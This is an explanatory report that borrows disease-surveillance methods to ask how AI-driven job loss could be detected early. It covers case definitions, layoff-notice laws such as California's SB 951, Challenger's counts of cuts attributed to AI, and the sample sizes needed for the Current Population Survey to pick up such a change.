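# Detecting AI-driven job loss early with the methods of disease surveillance

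## How disease surveillance works and how job loss is recorded

Monitoring for AI-driven job loss means repeatedly collecting and analyzing labor data to find out, while the numbers are still small, whether artificial intelligence is causing people to lose paid work. Economists and state agencies have started such trackers, mostly in the United States. Health departments have long faced a similar problem, since they must decide from late and incomplete reports whether a handful of odd cases is chance or the start of an epidemic. Epidemiologists have developed terms for judging how well a system does this. Many of these terms, though not all, also apply to monitoring job loss.

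AI displacement means loss of paid work, whether through layoffs, unfilled posts or cut hours, that would not have happened without AI. Establishing it requires showing that employment changed and that AI caused the change. Sources of evidence also differ in how soon they could reveal the loss. Weekly counts of people filing for unemployment benefits are available quickly but are very weak evidence of cause. A careful academic study of payroll records may provide strong evidence of cause, but only much later.

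### The surveillance loop

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes surveillance as a continuous routine in which staff collect data on a health event, analyze and interpret them, and pass the results to people who can act. The definition includes acting on the results. In Kentucky in 1983, health workers solicited reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. They spent $3,764 on staff and $535 on telephone bills, and found nine more cases than the ordinary system would have. They then gave preventive treatment to those patients' contacts, which the evaluators estimated prevented seven further infections.

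Labor monitoring has no last step as obvious as an injection. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, lists social programs, retraining and measures for particular sectors as the responses that better data would inform, but these are slower and less clearly defined.

Before a surveillance system can count events, someone has to write a case definition, the rule for which events to include. Disease case definitions often distinguish between confirmed, probable and suspected cases.

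### Hazard, exposure and outcome

Tracking AI displacement is more like tracking harm from pollution and chemicals than tracking infectious disease, because agencies can watch for pollution and chemical harm at several points along the path from cause to illness. *National Environmental Public Health Tracking Program* (McGeehin, Qualters and Niskar, 2004) describes three. Hazard monitoring records whether a harmful agent is present in the air, water or soil. Exposure tracking records whether the agent has reached people, ideally by measuring it in their blood or urine. Outcome surveillance, which the paper calls health-effect tracking, records who has fallen ill. For example, lead in old paint is a hazard, a child's blood lead level is an exposure, and a developmental disability is an outcome.

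Hazard data tend to arrive first but be the least predictive, while outcome data, which record the harm itself, arrive last. German and colleagues add that when years can pass between exposure and illness, getting exposure data quickly may be more useful than getting case reports quickly, because it leaves time to remove the source.

For AI, the hazard is software that can do part of a job. Exposure begins when an employer or a worker uses the software for that work, and the outcome is a lost job, an unfilled post or a shorter working week. Monitoring only the hazard will raise alarms about occupations where none of these outcomes has occurred.

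Economists use the word "exposure" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or already does. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) set the pattern by taking the tasks in each occupation and asking whether access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for each task by at least half without loss of quality. In the simplest version, the score is the share of tasks that pass, so an occupation with 8 passing tasks out of 20 scores 0.4. In environmental terms this is a measure of hazard, because it covers what a model could do whether or not anybody uses one. The Washington research institute Brookings separates this kind of exposure from usage, neither of which measures job loss, and notes that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure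 but low on usage.

### How accurate a system is

Suppose 10,000 people live in a town and 100 of them have a disease today. Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease at a given moment, is 1 percent. If 40 of the 100 fell ill during the past month, incidence, the rate of new cases over a period, is about 40 per 10,000 per month. Prevalence can rise while incidence stays flat if patients take longer to recover.

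Now suppose the health department's system reports 278 cases.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as a case | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not reported | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves out, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of reported cases that are real, here only 80 of 278, or about 29 percent, even though specificity is high.

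Positive predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer. If the number of sick people drops from 100 to 10 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system finds 8 true cases and reports about 200 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 4 percent. AI displacement is also rare in its early stages, so most of the events that look like it will have other causes. The same measures apply to whole outbreaks, where sensitivity is the share of true outbreaks that the system detects and positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real.

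A surveillance system with low sensitivity, meaning one that misses many cases, can still follow a trend if the share it misses stays roughly the same, German and colleagues point out. A change in reporting can distort the trend. Heightened awareness or a new diagnostic test can produce more reports with no more disease, so investigators of a suspected outbreak often begin by checking for such a change. Employers' statements about AI have the same weakness. Brookings warns that a chief executive has good reason to blame layoffs on AI when the real cause was over-hiring after the pandemic. A rise in layoffs attributed to AI may therefore partly reflect employers' greater readiness to blame it.

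Timeliness is the speed with which information passes through the system. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues measure it from exposure to the start of an intervention. The milestones in between are the first symptoms, a visit to a pharmacy or clinic, the record of that visit, its transfer to the health department, the alert and the investigation. Delays can occur at each one. German and colleagues cite a study of *Shigella*, a contagious gut infection, in which officials typically heard of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people in turn. For job loss, the timeline starts when a firm adopts an AI tool. The firm then leaves a post empty or dismisses a worker, a survey answer or benefit claim records the change, and the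 data eventually appear in a published table.

### Stocks and flows of jobs

Employment and unemployment are stocks, like prevalence, because each is the number of people in a given state at a given moment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures unemployment with the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that dates from 1940. It does not use benefit records, because they cover only people who have applied for benefits. Beech explains that people count as unemployed only if they had no job in the survey week and actively looked for one in the previous month.

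Someone who stops looking for work is therefore no longer counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can improve while jobs are being lost. Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that in November 2026 the number of US jobs fell by 6,000 and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent. The labor force had shrunk by about 178,000.

Hires and departures are flows, like incidence. The source for them is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, JOLTS for short, which divides departures (officially "separations") into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements. Over any period,

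change in employment = hires − (quits + layoffs and discharges + other separations).

Monthly hires and separations are much larger than the net change in employment they produce. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in that month. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) puts hires at 3.4 percent of employment, quits at 2.1 percent and layoffs at 1 percent, with the layoff rate near a historic low.

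At those rates, in an occupation of 1,000 people, 21 quit each month, 10 lose their jobs and about 2 leave for other reasons. Employers hire 34, so the occupation grows by one. If they hired 25 per 1,000 instead, the occupation would shrink by 0.8 percent a month, or about 9 percent over a year, with no rise in the rate of layoffs or other departures.

The people who bear that loss are hard to find in the records. A graduate who would have taken one of the missing jobs has not been laid off. Beech notes that unemployment insurance generally does not cover independent contractors or job-seekers without recent employment, and in some years most unemployed people did not apply for it. Federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but not of jobs they never open.

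There is some evidence that the change is taking this form. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Its researchers estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend, and say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so is growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen, so the estimate depends on whether the trend was a good guide to later employment. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

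### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Put side by side, the two vocabularies match fairly well.

| Disease surveillance | Surveillance of job loss |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI systems able to do part of a job |
| Exposure | AI in actual use on that work |
| Case | A job lost, a post unfilled or hours cut because of AI |
| Incidence | New losses per month; the nearest recorded flows are layoffs and hires |
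| Prevalence | People out of work now because of AI; the nearest recorded stock is unemployment |
| Baseline | The level expected if nothing unusual were happening |
| Outbreak | A rise in job loss above the baseline, large enough to warrant attention |
| Sentinel group | Workers whom AI should affect first, such as recent graduates |

The job losses in the right-hand column cannot be confirmed by a laboratory test, as a suspected case of hepatitis A can. The same dismissal might follow from a chatbot, a rise in interest rates or a lost contract, and the manager who ordered it may not be sure which. When an employer leaves a post unfilled, there is not even a dismissed worker to identify as a case. So nobody can fill in the accuracy table for AI displacement directly, because its columns require knowing which cases are true. Analysts instead measure excess displacement, meaning job loss in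 a group above what a stated baseline predicts, whatever cause anyone reports. This can establish that something changed, but not why. Environmental health surveillance has a similar limit, even though it can use blood tests. McGeehin and colleagues say that their network cannot answer questions about the causes of disease, only generate hypotheses for further research.

AI-driven job loss does not spread from worker to worker. Infectious outbreaks often appear as clusters, with several cases in one place within a few days, whereas a new AI product can reach offices all over the country at once. Many of the highly exposed clerical occupations are not especially concentrated in particular local labor markets, according to Brookings, so a map of job losses in those occupations might show no hot spot. Firms do imitate each other, which is a kind of contagion, but it spreads between employers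 rather than workers.

The last difference is that new jobs offset lost ones in total employment, whereas healthy newcomers don't reduce a count of cholera cases. Brookings cites research by David Autor and colleagues in which new occupations added to employment during earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology augmented people's work rather than automating it. AI spending also creates jobs. According to Rainey, investment in AI helped manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs in November 2026. Total employment can therefore stay flat while many workers are displaced, and a count of displaced workers can look alarming even when the labor market is healthy. Whoever runs a monitor has to choose between measuring gross job losses and the net change in employment, and state the choice.

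### Why earliness matters, and how things stood in autumn 2026

Help that arrives late has worked poorly in the past. Beech writes that trade shocks displaced millions of American workers over five decades, and that the data and the policies for responding were inadequate. Brookings cites work by Blanchard and Katz which found that employment in states that suffered a shock stayed on a permanently lower path. But false alarms waste money and attention, and Brookings expects any lasting effect of language models to take years to appear in employment data.

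The national figures in autumn 2026 showed no clear economy-wide effect of AI. Layoffs were low, and October's job openings rose most noticeably in finance and professional services, which Irwin counts among the fields most vulnerable to AI. Evidence on particular groups was mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who cannot get a job at a software firm may work in a shop instead and never be counted as unemployed. By then California also had its own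 tracker, the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), which uses the state's unemployment insurance claims.

For disease surveillance, Buehler and colleagues treat a negative result as reassuring only if the system has shown that it can detect an outbreak of the kind and size in question. By that standard, when a household survey of recent graduates finds no clear rise in unemployment, how reassuring the result is depends on how large a rise the sample could have missed.

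## What counts as a job lost to AI

A case definition usually specifies the kind of event, the people and places covered, the period, and the evidence required. With it, two officials who read the same file should reach the same answer, and a rise in the total should reflect more events rather than a change in judgment.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US epidemiologists called a case confirmed if a laboratory found the virus's genetic material. Someone with typical symptoms and a known contact but no such test was a probable case. For many diseases, symptoms alone are enough for a suspected case. Each looser grade includes more of the true cases but also more false ones, so it helps to report the grades separately.

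AI displacement could have grades of the same kind:

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A documented loss of paid work, plus one sign pointing to AI: the employer or its competitors use AI on that kind of work, or the employer has blamed AI | An insurer that uses a chatbot for claims lays off 50 claims clerks and gives no reason |
| Probable | Also, records from the time of the decision that link AI to the loss, and no better explanation | The insurer's project plan gave the clerks' tasks to the chatbot, claims are as numerous as before, and the work has not moved to another office |
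| Confirmed | Also, a comparison showing that more of these jobs would have survived without AI | The insurer put the chatbot in half its offices, chosen by lot, and those offices lost more clerks |

The confirmed grade applies to groups, not to individuals. Suppose the offices with the chatbot lost 50 of their 500 clerks while the other offices lost 20 of 500. AI then accounts for about 30 of the 50 losses, but nobody can say which 30. Epidemiologists can likewise estimate how many lung cancers in a population were caused by smoking, but they usually can't be certain whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. These comparisons also take time, so an early-warning system would have to rely mostly on suspected and probable cases.

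### Hard cases

If a clerk retires and the employer gives the work to software without advertising the post, paid work has disappeared although nobody lost a job. This counts as a case, and it can be graded probable because the payroll shows that the post existed. California legislators tried to capture such losses in SB 951, a 2026 law on layoffs caused by automation. One draft would have required employers to report posts held in the previous quarter that they had decided not to fill because of AI or other automation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 951*, 2026). A post that a growing firm would have created, but didn't, leaves no such record, so only a comparison between groups can detect it.

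A freelance illustrator whose client switches to an image generator has also lost paid work. The draft of SB 951 covered contractors who had worked for at least six of the previous twelve months. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that existing layoff law does not cover them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires layoff notices only for employees. Contractors who lose work to AI count as cases but do not appear in layoff notices or in most unemployment claims.

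Some employers lay people off to pay for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites press reports that Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund its AI infrastructure, and that Meta planned cuts of 20 percent or more, partly to offset similar spending. If those jobs would have survived without AI, they count as lost to AI, even though no software took over the work. California's law leaves them out because it covers only AI "replacing or automating employment positions." A monitor would do better to count them separately, because such layoffs can fall on occupations that AI cannot do at all and would probably stop if the investment boom ended.

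A cut in hours counts as a fraction of a lost job. If eight people each go from 40 hours a week to 35, they lose 40 hours in total, which counts as one full-time job. A pay cut with unchanged hours does not count as a case, because the amount of paid work is the same. It may still be a serious harm, but monitoring only jobs and hours would not detect it.

The hardest case is a firm that loses business to a rival using AI. A translation agency whose customers leave for a cheaper automated service may never have used AI itself. It will truthfully report that it laid off staff because it lost contracts, even though the layoffs would not have happened without AI. Such cases also make it misleading to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, because the rival grows while the agency shrinks, and AI appears to create jobs. Confirming these losses requires comparing whole industries or regions.

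### Stated causes and excess losses

Statisticians count deaths by the cause that a doctor or coroner writes on each death certificate. A stated-cause count of job losses works the same way, except that the employer usually supplies the cause. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of the available data for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag notes that surveys of workers are poorly suited to finding out why layoffs happen.

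An excess count ignores stated causes. For a given occupation or age group,

excess displacement = baseline employment − actual employment.

Suppose the baseline for claims clerks in one state is 10,000 and payroll records show 9,400. Excess displacement is 600 jobs, or 6 percent of the baseline. This figure includes dismissed clerks and unfilled posts without anyone having to identify them, but it also includes the effects of a recession. Analysts can remove some of those effects by subtracting the percentage shortfall in a similar occupation that makes little use of AI. If employment there is 4 percent below its own baseline, the subtraction leaves 2 percent, or 200 jobs. This works only if the recession alone would have reduced employment in both occupations by the same percentage.

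The two methods can give very different counts, as they did for COVID-19. For 2020 and 2021, governments reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in those years than would have died in normal times. Many people had died of COVID-19 without being tested, or in countries that register few deaths. Others died of something else because hospitals were full. The second method can also give the lower count. New Zealand recorded several dozen COVID-19 deaths over the two years, yet fewer people died there than expected, partly because border closures and lockdowns kept influenza out.

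Excess counts depend heavily on the baseline. The World Health Organization cut its estimate of excess deaths in Germany from about 195,000 to about 122,000 after critics pointed out a flaw in how it had projected normal deaths. A baseline for employment is much less reliable, because employment swings with interest rates, trade and hiring fashions, while deaths in a large country usually follow a fairly steady seasonal pattern. The baseline can also absorb the effect being studied. If AI has been shrinking an occupation for three years and analysts refit the trend each year, the trend will turn downward and the excess job losses will gradually disappear from the count.

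### Announced layoffs

The best-known US count of job cuts by stated cause comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts announced job cuts in November 2026 at 75,321, up 71 percent from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) puts the cuts attributed to AI from January to November at 142,393, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

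AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent over that year. Part of the rise came from a 41 percent fall in total cuts, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, with government cuts alone down 92 percent. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would still have more than doubled, to about 12 percent.

The monthly figures are too erratic to measure incidence. CME Group (2026) reports 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May, 40 percent of that month's total. The October figure was less than a sixteenth of November's, so it cannot have exceeded about 1,300, or 3 percent. A few large companies can produce swings of this size. The totals count announced cuts, and CME Group warns that they do not separate imminent layoffs from more distant ones. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A plan like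 that can put several years of job losses into one month's count.

The numbers are also small compared with ordinary turnover. Official figures for October 2026 imply about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month across the economy, while Challenger's AI count averages about 13,000. Most employers never announce their layoffs or give a public reason for them, so these figures don't show that AI causes less than 1 percent of layoffs. The count does reflect a change in which employers blame AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now blaming it, as well as technology companies.

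### Layoff notices and New York's question

Mass-layoff notices are better records in some respects, because the law requires them and they give the site, the date and the number of workers. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN, requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice. It covers plant closings that affect 50 or more people, layoffs of 50 to 499 people that make up at least a third of a site's full-time workforce, and any layoff of 500 or more. California's version applies to establishments with 75 or more employees and covers any layoff of 50 or more within 30 days.

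Since the notice comes before the layoff, the reporting delay is negative, which is rare in labor data. The dates are also useful for testing other trackers. The thresholds are the main weakness, because a large site in California could dismiss 40 people every month, or 480 in a year, without reaching the state's threshold.

In March 2025 New York began asking employers that file layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The form has a checkbox for this, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The state's rules apply to private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in New York (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In roughly the first year more than 160 companies filed notices, and according to the National Law Review none of them attributed layoffs to AI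 or automation.

None of the 160 New York companies ticked the box, although the question covers every kind of automation and asks only whether it contributed to the layoffs. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 160 companies that is about 2 percent, so employers in New York almost never tick the box. Yet Challenger counted 54,836 announced cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The two counts cover different companies and places, but it is hard to believe that automation contributed to none of New York's layoffs. Employers probably answer differently depending on who is asking.

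### Why employers misstate the cause

Companies have an incentive to blame AI when they announce layoffs to investors, because cutting staff to automate looks like better management than cutting staff after a bad year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59 percent admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders." When Jack Dorsey cut about 40 percent of staff at the payments company Block in February 2026, he wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools had changed how it could work. He may well be right, but he could have written the same message if the real reason was over-hiring.

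On a government form, employers have the opposite incentive. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a company that sells layoff software, described a "real reputational risk" in attributing layoffs to AI, in remarks reprinted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers who tick the box may get bad publicity, and so far they have faced few consequences for leaving it blank. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

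Employers may also not know whether AI caused a job loss. Goldschlag points out that a firm that adopts AI often reorganizes and makes other investments as well, so it cannot tell which change reduced its staff. This becomes harder the longer the firm has used AI. Stated causes should therefore be most reliable soon after adoption and become less reliable as AI spreads. In surveillance terms, sensitivity would fall while incidence rose, and a count based on stated causes could level off while job losses to AI were still increasing. Firms' answers to official surveys, in which over 95 percent report no effect of AI on their headcount, may have the same problem.

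### Requiring employers to report

Several legislatures have tried to improve on the checkbox. How they word the test for cause has a large effect on what a count can include. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records how the wording of California's law changed. Early versions covered hiring freezes "directly and primarily" due to AI or other automation. A later one required AI or other automation to have caused the layoff or freeze "in whole," and the Assembly committee accepted that hardly any business decision would meet that test. The signed version applies to layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation.

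Under that version, an employer must state how many layoffs are substantially due to automation, which tasks the technology will take over, and what type of system it is. This is close to the evidence that the probable grade requires. The state will publish quarterly totals, but they will combine AI with older kinds of automation, so anyone using them to track AI will first have to remove notices about technology such as warehouse robots. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, although the signed text does not contain one.

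A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would cover more of the hard cases. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year how many workers they had displaced, hours they had cut and posts they had chosen not to refill because of AI. They would also report jobs and hours added because of AI, so both gross and net losses could be counted. The legislature had passed the bill, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Even if the bill becomes law, annual reports would be too slow for early warning.

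The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require private companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and Giella writes that a public report would combine their answers. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-lead of the House version, said the data would also cover changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement. Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). "A factor" is a much looser test than "in substantial part," so the two standards would produce different totals from the same layoffs. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol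 Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions for this reason.

Business groups opposed California's bill for reasons that also apply to the federal proposal. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued that layoffs cannot be cleanly attributed to technology because it interacts with economic conditions, budgets and restructuring, and cited New York's blank checkboxes as evidence. It also objected that the bill gave employers duties for AI-related layoffs that they did not have for other layoffs of the same size. The California Chamber of Commerce considered the bill premature because the governor had already ordered a review of the state's layoff law. Labor unions replied that the government needs data before it can respond, and that employers' reports would be one source among several.

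Unequal duties would bias the data, which matters even to supporters of the policy. If blaming AI means more paperwork, employers will blame something else. Congress could reduce this bias by asking every employer that files a notice the same factual questions, such as which of the departing workers' tasks software now performs, and by attaching no extra duty to the answers. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, suggested to the senators that agencies link firms' survey answers to records of their hiring and wages. Employers would report their use of AI, which they know, and analysts would estimate its effect on jobs from the records.

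### Losses through hiring

Even perfectly honest layoff reports could miss most of the displacement. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, shows how with a simulated labor market of 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems enter as job applicants. People find openings slowly, while AI systems can apply to several firms in every period. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant, and it dismisses a human if an adequate AI is available and

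(human wage − cost of AI) × 12 periods > cost of firing.

With the wage set at 1 and the cost of firing at 2, an AI that costs 0.8 saves 2.4 over the twelve periods, so the firm dismisses. An AI that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, and the worker stays. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with the same market without AI:

| Cost of AI, relative to the human wage | Dismissals per run | Fall in the number of humans employed |
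|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 22 | 20.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 27.7 |

When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but AI applicants take openings that people would otherwise have filled. When AI is cheap, firms dismiss workers but also expand, and most of the dismissed workers find new jobs. A monitor that counted only layoffs would rank these four markets in nearly the reverse of the right order and would record the largest loss of employment as zero.

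This result comes from a model. Fofanah describes its parameters as stylized and does not use them to estimate numbers for real markets. In the model, wages are fixed, so people cannot keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, and the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited. The result still holds when each AI sends only one application per period instead of five, but it depends more on demand. If customers buy much more when prices fall, firms grow enough that displacement almost disappears.

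Palagashvili told the senators that the evidence on young workers in fields exposed to AI fits slower hiring better than layoffs, though some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, and the signed law instead calls for a report on AI and hiring from the state's employment department by January 2028.

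## How small an effect a sample can detect

Statisticians judge how much a null result like Fairlie and Wu's rules out by calculating the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true change that a study would have a given chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting with its sample.

### Deriving the minimum detectable effect

Suppose a survey compares unemployment in occupations that AI could largely do with unemployment in occupations that it could not. Even if the true rates are equal, the two samples will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference. For groups with n₁ and n₂ respondents and an unemployment rate near p, it is

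SE = √[deff × p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

The design effect, deff, is the variance of a survey estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size, in which every person has the same chance of selection. Surveys usually interview several people in one household or neighborhood, and these people resemble each other, so each extra interview adds less information. For unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the design effect is about 1.5, so the variance is about 50 percent larger.

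Analysts conventionally call a difference significant at the 5 percent level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone exceeds that only 5 percent of the time. But if the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short of the threshold half the time. To clear it 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

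minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

The 80 percent is the power of the test, or in surveillance terms, its sensitivity to a change of that size. The 5 percent is the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many respondents.

Statistical agencies often quote the significance threshold rather than the smallest change a survey can reliably detect, which makes the survey look more sensitive. The Current Population Survey is designed so that a monthly change of about 0.2 percentage points in the national unemployment rate is significant at the 90 percent confidence level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018). A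 true change of 0.2 points would pass that test only about half the time. For 80 percent power, the change would have to be about 0.3 points.

### What the Current Population Survey can detect

The Current Population Survey has 60,000 eligible households a month, the same as in 1981, although the population has since grown by 61 percent. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) adds that the response rate has dropped from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago. The answers of fewer than 50 respondents can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

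At one respondent per 3,500 people, a labor force of roughly 170 million yields about 48,600 respondents. An analyst who compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the least exposed quarter therefore has about 12,000 people in each group. With unemployment at 4 percent,

SE = √[1.5 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1/12,000 + 1/12,000)] = 0.0031,

or 0.31 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.87 points.

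That minimum detectable effect is for a gap between the groups in a single month. To detect whether the gap has widened, a monitor must subtract an earlier gap, which has its own error. If the two samples are independent, the standard error grows by a factor of √2 and the minimum detectable effect rises to 1.2 points, or about half a million extra unemployed people in the most exposed quarter of the labor force. BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* says the samples are independent only if they are at least 17 months apart, because the survey returns to the same households over 16 months.

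Estimates for young workers are much less precise. About 13 million people aged 22 to 25 are in the labor force, which gives 3,700 respondents, or roughly 900 in each group if exposure is spread among them as it is among older workers. Their unemployment rate is also higher, assumed here to be 7 percent, which further increases the standard error.

| Most exposed quarter against least exposed quarter | Respondents per group | Smallest detectable gap in one month | Smallest detectable widening of the gap |
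|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 12,000 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 900 | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

If unemployment among exposed young workers rose by 2 percentage points relative to the others, a serious deterioration, this comparison would detect it only about one time in six.

The same arithmetic applies to employment. A count of n respondents has a relative standard error of about √(deff/n). Comparing two groups of 900 at two dates involves four such counts, so with a design effect of 1.5 the standard error is √(4 × 1.5/900), or about 8 percent, and the smallest detectable relative fall is about 20 percent. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues now puts the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations at 19 percent. A household survey could easily miss a gap that large.

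The survey is close to useless for single occupations. If 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 work as programmers, the sample will include about 29 of them, and chance alone will typically move that count by 19 percent or more. Goldschlag calls the survey inappropriate for studying groups like this one. Testing dozens of occupations separately also produces false alarms. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and is left out of any comparison by AI exposure.

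Averaging several months of data reduces the standard error, but by less than averaging independent samples would, because many of the respondents are the same from month to month. In one of BLS's worked examples, on employment among Black Americans, the standard error of a quarterly average is 0.86 times that of a single month. With three independent samples, it would be 0.58 times. Averaging helps more with unemployment estimates, because people move in and out of unemployment faster.

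Fairlie and Wu used data for June, July and August. If there are about 4 million recent graduates in the labor force, the survey reaches some 1,150 of them each month. Even if the three months were separate samples, the survey could reliably detect a rise between two summers only if it were about 2 points or more. Using several earlier summers as the baseline would lower that threshold somewhat, but comparing recent graduates with older ones or with young people without degrees, as the paper also does, would raise it. So the result is good evidence against a jump of 4 or 5 points but weak evidence against a rise of 1 point.

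### What the null results leave open

The best-known regular comparison of workers more and less exposed to AI comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. It groups occupations by exposure score, follows each group's employment and unemployment in the Current Population Survey, and measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the first edition, from October 2025, found no clear relationship between exposure and changes in employment or unemployment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The occupational mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the acceleration had begun before that release. The update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI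 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses an extreme case to work out how much job loss could have occurred without showing up in the Budget Lab comparison. In this case, which the paper calls full conversion, employers cut an hour of employment for every hour AI saves. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Over the dates of the Budget Lab comparison, that is about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use. If AI saved 2 percent of the hours of 160 million workers, full conversion would mean about 3 million fewer jobs.

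The next step is to predict what full conversion would look like in the employment data. Nobody has good figures for AI hours in each occupation, so Meng and Chen assume that they are proportional to observed exposure, a score between 0 and 1 built from records of what people use an AI product for. Their model is

change in log employment = −q × D × exposure.

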